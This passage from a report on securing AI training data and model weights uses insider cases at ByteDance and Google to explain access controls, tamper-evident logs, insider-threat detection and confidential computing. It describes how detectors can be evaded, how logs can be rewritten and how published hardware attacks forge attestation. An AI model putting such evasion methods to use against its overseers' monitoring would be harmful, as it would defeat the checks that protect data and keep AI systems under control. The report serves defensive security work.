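ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former intern of interfering with a research project in its commercial technology team in June and July 2024. The company says he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. According to an internal notice described by Marketing-Interactive, he wrote and modified code to attack the team's training tasks, which wasted resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August.

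Rumours spread that October that the intern had tampered with thousands of graphics chips and caused more than $10 million in damage, according to eWeek. ByteDance denied that the damage was so extensive. It told the BBC that he had worked for the advertising technology team and had no experience with its AI Lab. The company also said that the interference did not affect its official projects or other business, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

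ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*, reports that a Beijing court accepted the case, which means only that it agreed to hear it. The amount is about a ninth of the rumoured damage, but it is ByteDance's own figure, and the company has an interest in both winning the case and reassuring customers. The motive and method are also ByteDance's allegations.

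The alleged method does not require theft. Training can run for weeks, and a small change in the code can stop it, slow it down or spoil the weights it produces. A stopped run is expensive but obvious. If the run finishes with slightly worse weights, the team may look for a scientific explanation, because experiments often disappoint without any tampering.

### Limiting what one person can do

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. In the hospital described earlier, a radiologist could read and label the scans assigned to them, but could not open the rest of the archive or change a colleague's labels. This is the main defence against people reading data without a reason, because they cannot open most of it.

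Google said it already applied least privilege to the secrets Ding took. His lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Tighter limits would probably have reduced what he could take, since he wrote software for the data centres and may not have needed the internal specifications of a network card. But he needed many of the documents about the systems he worked on, so least privilege could not have kept those from him. At ByteDance, limiting the intern's write access to his own experiments would have blocked the alleged sabotage if the code he changed belonged to other people's runs.

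Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The engineer who trains the hospital's model should not also approve it for the model registry, and the radiologist who labels a scan should not be the only one who checks the label. A team like ByteDance's could let an intern propose changes to shared training code but have someone else merge them and start the run. Separation of duties would do little against copying, which takes only one person, but it would have helped in Google's first investigation, where the company relied on Ding's statement that he had deleted the files. An investigator who examined his earlier uploads before closing the case could have found the theft three weeks sooner.

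Two-person approval is a stricter rule that blocks a single action, such as exporting a dataset, publishing a model or changing a running training job, until a second authorised person agrees. If Google had required this for any upload from a work laptop to a personal account, Ding would have needed someone else's approval for 129 files on his first day of uploading. A rule that covered only the export of original documents would have missed him, since he uploaded PDFs he had made himself. The approval has to cover any file leaving the network, whatever its form.

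The second person must also be free to refuse. Ding's intern scanned his badge because he asked her to, and a junior colleague might approve a senior engineer's export just as readily. A reviewer at ByteDance might have caught the hostile code, but reviewers can miss a harmful change that looks like an ordinary mistake, especially when they have dozens of other changes to read.

Short-lived credentials are keys or logins that expire after hours or days unless the system renews them. They are most useful against outsiders, because a stolen key soon stops working. An expiry date might have made the key that Cursor had given Fireworks AI useless before the thief could copy much. Short-lived credentials do much less against employees, who can keep renewing them. Ding still worked at Google throughout his uploads and could have renewed his access each morning, and the ByteDance intern was still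 employed in June and July. Expiry helps with insiders mainly when it is tied to the task, so that a person who moves to another project automatically loses access to the old one.

Even when a company revokes an insider's access promptly, the insider may still be able to delete files and keep copies. Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour after the tip. He could not log in the next morning, but he could still use his laptop, and he deleted thousands of PDF files from it before Google locked it remotely. Google could not reach the copies in his personal account.

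An organisation can also let people compute on data without downloading it. In the hospital, an engineer would send a training program to the platform that holds the scans. The platform would run the program, return the accuracy figures to the engineer and send the weights to the registry. For documents that people have to read, the organisation can provide a remote window that shows pages but blocks copying into other programs. This would have prevented the first step Ding took, which was pasting text into Notes. He could still have photographed the screen, but photographing 14,000 pages takes far more time and effort than copying them.

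When engineers can compute on data without downloading it, someone must still check what comes out of the system. A dishonest engineer could write a program that returns a patient's scan disguised as a table of results, and a trained model's weights may contain memorised training data. Preventing downloads also does not protect against sabotage, because a saboteur wants to put something into the system.

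None of these controls would have stopped both men at every stage. The most effective controls against copying would have been a block or a second approval on uploads to personal accounts, together with a window that prevented copying. Narrow write access combined with review by someone else would have been most effective against the alleged sabotage. A company could therefore strictly limit exports and still be exposed to an intern with permission to edit the training code.

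### RAND's security levels

Developers also need to decide which attackers they intend to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, sets out five security levels for this purpose and recommends measures for each. It also identifies 38 ways of stealing weights. Later work on protecting models often uses the report's security levels.

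| Level | Attackers whom the system should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

Protection against insiders begins at the third security level (SL3), so a developer can have respectable defences against professional hackers and still be vulnerable to its own staff. Stopping a state that recruits or coerces an employee requires more than SL3, because the state combines the employee's access with an intelligence agency's skill and money. The report recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, hardening the software staff use to work with them, and running a programme to detect insider threats. It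 concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from governments' security agencies.

The levels measure protection against the theft of weights. A developer could reach SL3 for its weights and still keep chip designs, like those Ding took, on an internal website that thousands of people can read. The levels also do not measure protection against sabotage of training runs.

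Google DeepMind adopted the scale in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, which recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might acquire. These recommendations are goals and do not show which level the company has reached.

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic reported using more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit relies on the size of the weights. At one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, to copy a one-terabyte file. The same limit would hardly have slowed Ding, because 14,000 pages of PDF are tiny by comparison.

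Anthropic's policy at the time also didn't require these protections to stop "sophisticated insiders", the people best placed to steal the weights because they had, or could request, access to systems that process them. This exclusion may have been realistic, but it means that a company can adopt two-person approval and still not claim to be safe from its own engineers.

### Does tight access slow research?

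Engineers learn from documents that nobody expected them to need. Someone investigating a slow training run may have to look at the chip, the network and another team's code, and asking permission at each step could turn an afternoon's work into a week's. Tight limits can also encourage people to work around them. The badge scanning at Google was a small example, in which employees who disliked an attendance rule made one of the company's security signals less reliable.

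The time spent on approvals depends heavily on which actions need them. Suppose each person on a team of 50 makes two requests a day, and each request takes a reviewer five minutes. Reviewing then takes more than eight hours a day, not counting the time people spend waiting. If only exports and changes to shared training runs need approval, most daily reading of data can continue as before. At five such requests a day, reviewing takes 25 minutes.

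Letting many employees read internal documents can make theft harder to prosecute. Ding's lawyers argued that Google's documents were not secret because they circulated so widely, and prosecutors had to show that Google had protected them. The jury rejected the argument, but it might succeed against a company with looser controls. Sabotage slows research too. If ByteDance's account is accurate, one person with permission to change code wasted its team's time and computing power over two months.

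Neither case includes a measurement of how much a given limit would have hindered research, so the comparison rests partly on judgement. The argument for controlling exports and write access is strong, because exports and writes are rare and a single bad one can do great damage. How tightly to limit ordinary reading depends on the data. Patients' scans and customers' conversations justify narrow access even if it slows work, since the people in them bear the harm from misuse. For technical documents that many engineers use every day, blocking bulk copying will often be better than keeping colleagues from reading them.

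## Access logs and how to make them trustworthy

Access limits reduce what an insider can reach, but some people must still read and change the data to do their jobs. An access log records what they do with it. The log is useful only if it is detailed enough, nobody can secretly rewrite it, and someone checks it in time. Google, for example, had records of Linwei Ding's uploads but did not search them in time.

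### What a record needs to contain

Suppose a radiologist at the hospital changes the label on one scan from "tumour" to "clear". A useful record of the change would look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person or program | Radiologist 31, using the annotation tool |
| Dataset version | Chest X-rays, version 12 before the change and 13 after |
| Action | Changed the label of scan 4127 from "tumour" to "clear" |
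| Volume | One label |
| Time | 3 March, 14:06 |
| Purpose | Second reading of disputed scans |
| Approval | Radiologist 12 |

To trace a changed label, an investigator needs a log that records the person, dataset version, action and time. Knowing how much was changed, why, and whether it was approved helps the investigator judge whether the change was legitimate. Relabelling one scan with a colleague's approval is routine, but relabelling 4,000 in an hour without approval would need an explanation.

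This record doesn't show which models were trained on the changed label. Finding them requires an entry for each training run that lists a run number, the exact dataset version, the code and settings, any earlier model the run started from, and a hash of the resulting weights. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends unique identifiers for datasets and runs so that developers can trace a model back to its data. The hospital could then search for runs that used version 13, or any later version containing the changed label, and check in the model registry which of the resulting models it had deployed. Without a record of the starting model, it would miss any model that engineers built from an affected one but trained on other data.

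Someone could change the files without changing the version number, so the log should also store a hash of each version. The NSA recommends saving every lasting change to a data item, even a crop or a resize, as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. That keeps the original label available for comparison. These records show only that a model was trained on the changed label, not how much the label affected the model's diagnoses.

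### How to expose a rewritten log

An administrator who runs the log server can normally edit its files. They could delete entries, change their times or attribute them to a colleague. Anyone who steals the administrator's password can do the same. Storing a hash of the log on the same server doesn't help, because the administrator can replace the hash too.

A hash chain ties each entry to all the entries before it. The system hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry, hashes the two together, and continues in this way. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash formula, then

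hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing entry 500 changes h₅₀₀ and therefore every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches their copy.

Checking a single entry this way is slow. To check the first entry in a log of a million, an auditor would need all 999,999 later entries, including records about people unrelated to the investigation.

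A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. With eight entries, the system hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, repeating this until the eight hashes are reduced to four, then two, then a single top value. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the hospital gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor uses these to recompute the top value.

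Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a billion entries, it would need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

An administrator could still alter an entry and rebuild the whole chain or tree, which takes a computer seconds for a million entries. The hospital therefore has to publish the top value regularly somewhere the administrator cannot change it, such as with an outside auditor or another hospital. Any change to an older entry then produces a top value that differs from the published one. NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger of data changes, where people can add entries but not change or remove old ones, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. With a Merkle tree, the hospital can use a small set of hashes to prove that today's log contains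 all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

If the hospital publishes the top value every hour, the administrator has up to an hour to rewrite new entries without being caught. Sending each entry immediately to a second server, run by other people, shortens that time. It also preserves the original entries, whereas a mismatched top value proves only that someone changed the log.

Hashes cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. If an administrator turns off logging before changing the label, the hash tree is still valid, and photographing a screen creates no log entry. The hospital can make some gaps visible by having the system log a short entry every minute, or by comparing independent records. If the storage system counted 5,000 reads and the training platform's records account for only 4,000, someone should investigate the other 1,000.

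A Merkle tree also preserves false entries. If a thief uses a radiologist's password, the log will permanently name the radiologist.

### Why false alarms outnumber real attacks

People can't read millions of log entries a day, so organisations use software to search them. Fixed rules can catch known kinds of misuse, such as an export without approval. Anomaly detection looks for unfamiliar misuse by learning what activity is normal and raising an alarm when something differs. It might flag an engineer who opens files from a team they have never worked with.

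Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours, or a day's work for about 100 analysts.

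*From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest close to 1,000, though some estimates exceed 10,000. A better detection rate would hardly help the company in this example. Catching every malicious event would add only one true alarm every ten days, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would remove 9,000 false alarms a day.

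Security teams can also reduce false alarms by telling the software to ignore certain activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An insider who knows about an exception could use it to avoid detection.

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to detect suspicious access while trying to keep false alarms low. The system compares a person's role, team, projects and meetings with the people who have previously opened a document. A neural network represents the person and the document as lists of numbers, and learns to make the lists similar when that kind of person would normally open that document. The further apart the lists are, the more suspicious the access. Google has few recorded attacks to learn from, so it trains the system on ordinary activity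 and on artificial pairings of people and documents that stand in for suspicious access.

Facade also ignores an unusual access if several people with similar colleagues open similar material at about the same time, because they probably share a work reason. This filter is based on the assumption that compromising several people is harder than compromising one, so a group of insiders working together could use it to avoid detection.

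Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade by mixing simulated attacks with real activity at Google. For single events, such as opening one sensitive document, they report a false alarm rate as low as 0.0003 per cent. At 10 million events a day, that would produce about 30 false alarms daily. They accept that such a strict setting misses more attacks. Facade also relies on rogue employees behaving unusually for their role, and Ding would not have looked out of place opening documents about his own systems.

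### Measured results on insider detection

Few companies publish their logs, so many researchers test detectors on the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, a collection of simulated company records. In one version, 7,316 of 32,770,222 activities are malicious, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). That is about one in 4,500, compared with one in a million in the example above. A detector with the same 99 per cent detection rate and 0.1 per cent false alarm rate would be right in about 18 per cent of its alarms on CERT, compared with 0.1 per cent in that example. The innocent activity in CERT is also more predictable than real people's behaviour, as Kantchelian and colleagues point out, so false alarm rates may be higher on real logs.

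Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, tested a system on records of 252 employees over 501 days from that version of the CERT dataset. The data is synthetic, although they describe it as real company data. A simple threshold detector identified every insider but raised about 80 false alarms a day. Requiring several kinds of evidence before raising an alarm reduced this to 6.3 a day, but the system then identified only 81.4 per cent of the insiders. Of the employees it flagged, 57.6 per cent were insiders.

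That version of CERT has 70 insiders, who make up more than a quarter of its employees, a far higher share than in a normal company. The published rates match a system that found 57 of them and wrongly flagged 42 other employees. The full version has 1,000 employees. If the system wrongly flagged the same share of the 748 employees missing from the smaller version, it would flag about 270 people in total, including the 57 insiders.

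Waiting for more evidence also delays the response. In a separate simulation by Kausar and colleagues, waiting reduced confirmed false alarms from 33.7 per run to 0.2 but raised the average time to detect an insider from about 20 steps to 53. An insider can copy a lot of data while the system waits for confirmation.

Language models can read several kinds of records together, such as logins, chat messages and file transfers. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of simulated company activity, in which misuse by three insiders produced only 106 of the 2,904 records. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised on ordinary activity, so a buyer who compared only the verdicts could choose a model that overwhelms analysts.

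In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then logged into the employee's account. The better models recognised that the employee was a victim, while others detected the attack but blamed the employee. Flynt also found that requiring two warning signs before raising an alarm missed a careless employee who had left an access key in code, because that mistake produced only one sign. A company may therefore need to require less evidence to raise an alarm about an exposed key than about suspected theft.

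Results from companies' own systems are closer to everyday use but leave more questions unanswered. *RedChronos* (2025) describes a language model system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It could reduce the number of log samples analysts have to examine by about 90 per cent, an estimate based on past logs. That reduction would still leave 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example, and it is safe only if the discarded samples contain no attacks.

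Microsoft's detector achieved much higher precision, the share of alarms that are real. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts and judged 80.1 per cent to be correct. The detector covers attacks in general, not just those by insiders, and looks for missed activity within security incidents, where attacks are much more common than in a company's full logs. Precision was lowest, at 72.9 per cent, for alerts about an attacker first getting in, because an unusual but innocent login can look much the same. The grades don't measure how many attacks the detector missed.

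### What Hugging Face detected and Uber did not

Hugging Face discovered its July 2026 intrusion through its logs. A language model separated likely attacks from everyday noise in the security records, and connections between several warning signs revealed the break-in. Investigators then took hours instead of days to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and distinguish real damage from decoy activity.

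The intruder still spent a weekend moving through Hugging Face's systems before being detected. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that earlier warnings took too long to reach someone who could act on them.

When an intruder stole Uber drivers' data, "no alerts were triggered" because the intruder used valid credentials and data flows, according to Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general, quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Uber had set up the storage area for Fireworks' work, and Uber's cloud security team oversaw it.

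Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026) reports that Uber's investigation later established that the intruder took the data on 7 October. Uber or Fireworks must therefore have had some record of the access, even though it raised no alarm. According to the timeline in David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the theft happened a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. Disabling the credentials immediately could have prevented the theft.

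The two intrusions left very different traces. At Hugging Face, the intruder ran commands, collected passwords and moved between groups of computers, which gave the software several unusual events to connect. At Uber, the intruder read files through a connection meant for Fireworks to read them. David recommends restricting a supplier's key to certain networks, but this may not have helped if the requests came through Fireworks' own systems. An alert for an unusual volume of reading might have worked better if Fireworks normally read only a few licences at a time.

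### Logs are sensitive data too

A detailed log can become another copy of the data it is supposed to protect. People paste passwords, patient notes and unpublished code into prompts, so a log that stores every prompt stores those too. Cursor's stolen agent sessions, for example, contained credentials.

The hospital can avoid much of this by logging a scan's number and hash instead of the scan itself. If it needs to keep prompts, it can remove passwords and keys from the text before storing it, and let fewer people read that text than the rest of the log. The log also contains personal information about staff, including when they work and which patients' records they open.

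Even a Merkle proof can leak information, because it includes the hash of a neighbouring entry. If that entry could take only a few thousand possible values, the auditor could hash each one and see which matches. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

An append-only log can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data. NSA acknowledges that organisations may need to remove older material. One solution is to store each entry's details separately with a random value, and keep only a hash of the two in the permanent log. The hospital can then delete the details and the random value without breaking the tree, but it can no longer tell an investigator what the entry contained.

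Keeping logs for longer gives thieves more to steal, but deleting them early can destroy the evidence of a slow theft. When Google searched Ding's network history, his last upload to his first account was more than seven months old. If Google had kept only six months of records, it would have missed every upload to that account. The hospital could keep prompts for a few weeks and basic records of who accessed what for several years.

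### The EU's record-keeping rules

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

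These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. The hospital's X-ray model would probably fall under the later date.

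The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but the new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late. A system on the market before its date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A private hospital could therefore use an older X-ray product for years without these duties applying.

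Article 12 covers events in the operation of an AI system, so a supplier could comply with it and still have no record of which employee copied the training data. It also does not require a hash chain or a Merkle tree. A hospital that wants to trace a changed label, or catch an administrator who edits the log, has to arrange its own data-access logs and tamper detection.

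## Encryption of stored, moving and in-use data

Encryption can make a copied scan unreadable to a thief who doesn't have the key, which a log showing who copied it cannot do. NSA asks organisations to encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing. Different people can still read the data in each of these states.

One of the hospital's training records, scan 4127 with its label, is stored on encrypted disks at the integration centre. A burglar who takes a disk gets only scrambled data. But the storage system decrypts the record for every person or program with permission to read it, and for anyone who has stolen their login. Administrators who can use the key can also read it.

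When the AI platform copies the record to the training machine, the two computers usually encrypt the connection with TLS, which also protects online banking. Someone who taps the network can see which machines exchange data and how much, but can't read the data. The computers at both ends still hold the scan in readable form. Some networks also route traffic through a machine that decrypts it for inspection and then encrypts it again, so that machine's administrators can also read it.

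Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data during processing, because a training program cannot learn from an encrypted scan. It has to decrypt the scan into memory, where the machine's administrators can read it. If the hospital rents the machine, the cloud provider can read it too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that running a language model on someone else's computer exposes the model's weights just as it exposes users' prompts and answers.

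The NSA recommends AES-256, a widely used encryption algorithm with a key of 256 random bits, and considers it resistant to quantum computers. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many to try, so a thief looks for a copy of the key instead.

### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption gives each record its own key. If the hospital instead encrypted a million scans with one key, every program that reads any scan would need that key, and a single leak would expose every scan.

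To store scan 4127, the software generates a random data key and encrypts the scan with it. It then sends the data key to a key management service, which encrypts it with a master key that never leaves the service. The software stores the encrypted data key and erases the readable one. If x is the scan, d its data key and K the master key, the hospital keeps

E_d(x) and E_K(d),

where E_d means encryption with the key d. To read the scan, a program sends E_K(d) to the service. The service checks the program's permission, records the request and returns d, which decrypts the scan.

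A thief who copies the whole store gets a million encrypted scans and their encrypted keys, but cannot decrypt any of them without K. Stealing one unencrypted data key would let the thief read only one scan.

Organisations also rotate their keys, replacing them from time to time, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. To rotate the master key, the service decrypts each data key with the old master key and encrypts it with a new one. For a million scans of 10 megabytes each, with a 32-byte data key per scan, this means re-encrypting 32 megabytes of keys instead of 10 terabytes of scans. But rotating the master key doesn't change the data keys, so a thief who has already obtained d can still read scan 4127. To prevent this, the hospital would have to re-encrypt the scan with a new data key, which would not protect any copy the thief had already taken.

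Destroying an encryption key can also delete data. Old copies of a scan may survive in backups that are hard to find and erase individually, but they all become unreadable once nobody has the key. The NSA lists this method, called cryptographic erasure, among the ways to clear a drive before reusing or discarding it.

Deleting one patient's records this way takes some planning. If the hospital stores each encrypted data key beside its scan, the backups contain both. Making the patient's scans in the backups unreadable then requires destroying the master key, which would do the same to every other patient's scans. The hospital can avoid this by giving each patient a separate master key, or by keeping the encrypted data keys in a separate store from which it can erase every copy. Destroying a key also doesn't affect readable copies, such as a scan a researcher exported, or a model that has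 memorised the scan.

### Why stolen credentials defeat storage encryption

Encryption can work as designed and still not stop a thief who has the login of a program that is allowed to read the research set. When the thief requests scan 4127, the storage system checks the login, obtains the data key, decrypts the scan and sends it over an encrypted connection to the thief's computer, which decrypts the traffic.

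The intruders who took data from Uber and Cursor used credentials that had permission to read it. Encrypting the disks would not have stopped them if the storage system decrypted data for anyone using those credentials, as many systems do.

The hospital can make a stolen login less useful by granting permission to copy files separately from permission to decrypt them. A backup program, for example, needs to copy every scan but not read any, so a thief with its login would get only encrypted files. The key management service can also limit how many data keys each user or program can request in an hour. This works well for a radiologist who opens 50 scans a day, but it does little to protect the login of a training program, which may need all million scans overnight.

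### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment protects data while a program is using it. It is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. A hospital could use one to train a model on patient scans on rented computers without letting the cloud provider see the scans.

The processor encrypts the environment's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and blocks other software from reading or changing that memory. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX much easier to use than SGX, but TDX users must trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing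 mode extends the protection to GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs.

Even with isolation, the cloud provider could load a program that sends the scans elsewhere. The hardware therefore computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of the code as it loads. If anyone alters the training program, the measurement changes.

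Remote attestation lets the hospital check that measurement from a distance:

1. The hospital sends the environment a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The chip signs a report containing the random number, the measurement and a public key that the environment has just created. The chip's signing key has a certificate that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved.
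4. If they match, the hospital encrypts the data key with the environment's public key. Only the approved program can recover it and open the scans.

A key management service can apply this rule automatically by releasing a dataset's keys only to code with a specific measurement, so a stolen login is no longer enough to get them. On a machine with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, the hospital needs reports from both. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't check it for mistakes. If the approved program mistakenly writes patients' scans to an open disk, its measurement will still match, so someone has to review the code before approving it.

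Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, follows the same pattern on Apple's own chips. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), the user's device checks that the servers run software whose measurement appears in a public, append-only log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Outside researchers can examine the software. The servers delete the request after answering, and Apple's administrators have no remote login that would let them read it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address.

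Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so its users still have to trust that Apple built the hardware as described. However, Apple could not secretly switch to different software, because users' devices would not send requests to servers running it.

### How much slower protected computing is

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without protection on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection slowed a language model's answers by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-tuned software and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software.

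Much of that difference comes from how the processor gives instructions to a GPU. Encryption adds about 12 millionths of a second to each instruction, however little work the instruction involves. In one test, each step of text generation required about 181 instructions, and protection made the step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the instructions into one. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reviews earlier measurements on NVIDIA's older H100 chips, in which transfers between processor and GPU were also an important source of delay.

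Tuning cannot remove the slowdown caused by encrypting traffic between GPUs. GPUs exchange results constantly during training, and protection made Asad and Grunseid's training runs about 10 to 13 per cent slower. At 13 per cent, a 30-day run takes almost 34 days. The slowdown rose to 24 per cent when they used a more compact number format, which speeds up the arithmetic but leaves much of the traffic unchanged.

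Chrapek and colleagues found that protection slowed language models by 4 to 8 per cent on an H100 GPU. On Intel processors without a GPU, it generally reduced the text generated per second by less than 10 per cent, but by up to 24 per cent when the model was spread across two processors.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, but their unfavourable results for standard software and training make the study more credible. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works.

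### Physical attacks on protected memory

A server's processor encrypts data before sending it to memory modules outside the processor. To protect large amounts of memory quickly, Intel and AMD servers use encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. Someone who watches the connection between the processor and memory can therefore recognise a repeated value without the encryption key. By matching encrypted values to data they already know, they can gradually build a dictionary of encrypted values and the data they represent.

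Two attacks published in 2025 used a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket to watch this traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built such a board for under $1,000 and extracted the key that an SGX machine uses for attestation. WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory, also for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier estimate put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

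TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date security status. That key let an attacker sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. The paper also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as its own, which let it pass the checks while running GPU programs without protection. A hospital that relied on those checks would have released its data key to a machine whose operator could read everything. On AMD's latest processors, TEE.fail recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

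Battering RAM, also from 2025, interferes with the memory instead of only watching it. Its circuit board makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can read or replace protected data through the other address. The board behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks for duplicate addresses. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the attack gave full read and write access to SGX memory and produced false attestations on AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says the board costs less than 50 euros.

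Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop such attacks. Intel said it had stated this limit in 2021 and would not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It added that a memory integrity setting on some newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept to the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says that the company plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

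The vendors' position matches their technical documents, but it does not address the cloud provider, the party many customers most want to keep out. The provider controls the server's software and can also open the case. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises large and small companies for exaggerating what these environments protect against.

The risk depends on where the server is. At a large cloud provider, an attacker must get equipment past guards and colleagues. In some blockchain networks, anyone can connect a server from home and gain trust by presenting an attestation. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers also verify a server's location, or accept only particular processors known to be in a secure building.

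### Attacks and fixes in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can also stop new data from reaching memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot tell that it is out of date. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that the attack gave them full control of a protected machine but had a more limited effect on AMD. The attacker needs control of the server's software, a board costing under $200 and brief physical access to install the board. A simple software update cannot fix the weakness, and Intel and AMD again said that their designs do not cover physical attacks.

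Other attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, so an intruder who takes over a provider's software remotely could use them. StackWarp lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to The Hacker News (2026). AMD has released fixes (AMD, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*).

AMD's processors also contain a separate security processor, which sets up the protection and manages its records. Three attacks from one research group exploit how this security processor communicates with memory. Fabricked misdirects memory traffic while the server starts, and Tom's Hardware reports that it succeeded every time. XCA's *Staleus* describes how a host can make the security processor read outdated memory and so gain access to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), the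 host diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The set-up appears to succeed, but part of the memory protection is never switched on, so the host can read the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that AMD had listed new security firmware for Mior, dated 12 August 2026, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. Customers have to wait for their server maker to distribute the platform firmware. Attestation reports include firmware versions, so a hospital can refuse to release keys to a machine with outdated security firmware.

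Memory encryption also doesn't hide which parts of memory a program uses. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to research in which a host traced this memory use on Intel TDX. If a language program looks up each word of a prompt in a table, the order of the lookups could reveal the words. AMD considers such leaks a known limit of its own product and advises developers to write programs whose behaviour does not depend on secret data.

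### Computing on data that stays hidden

Secure multi-party computation avoids giving any single computer the readable data. Suppose two hospitals want to know their combined number of cases of a rare tumour without revealing their own counts. Hospital A has 12 cases and hospital B has 30. They use two servers run by different operators, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of each number.

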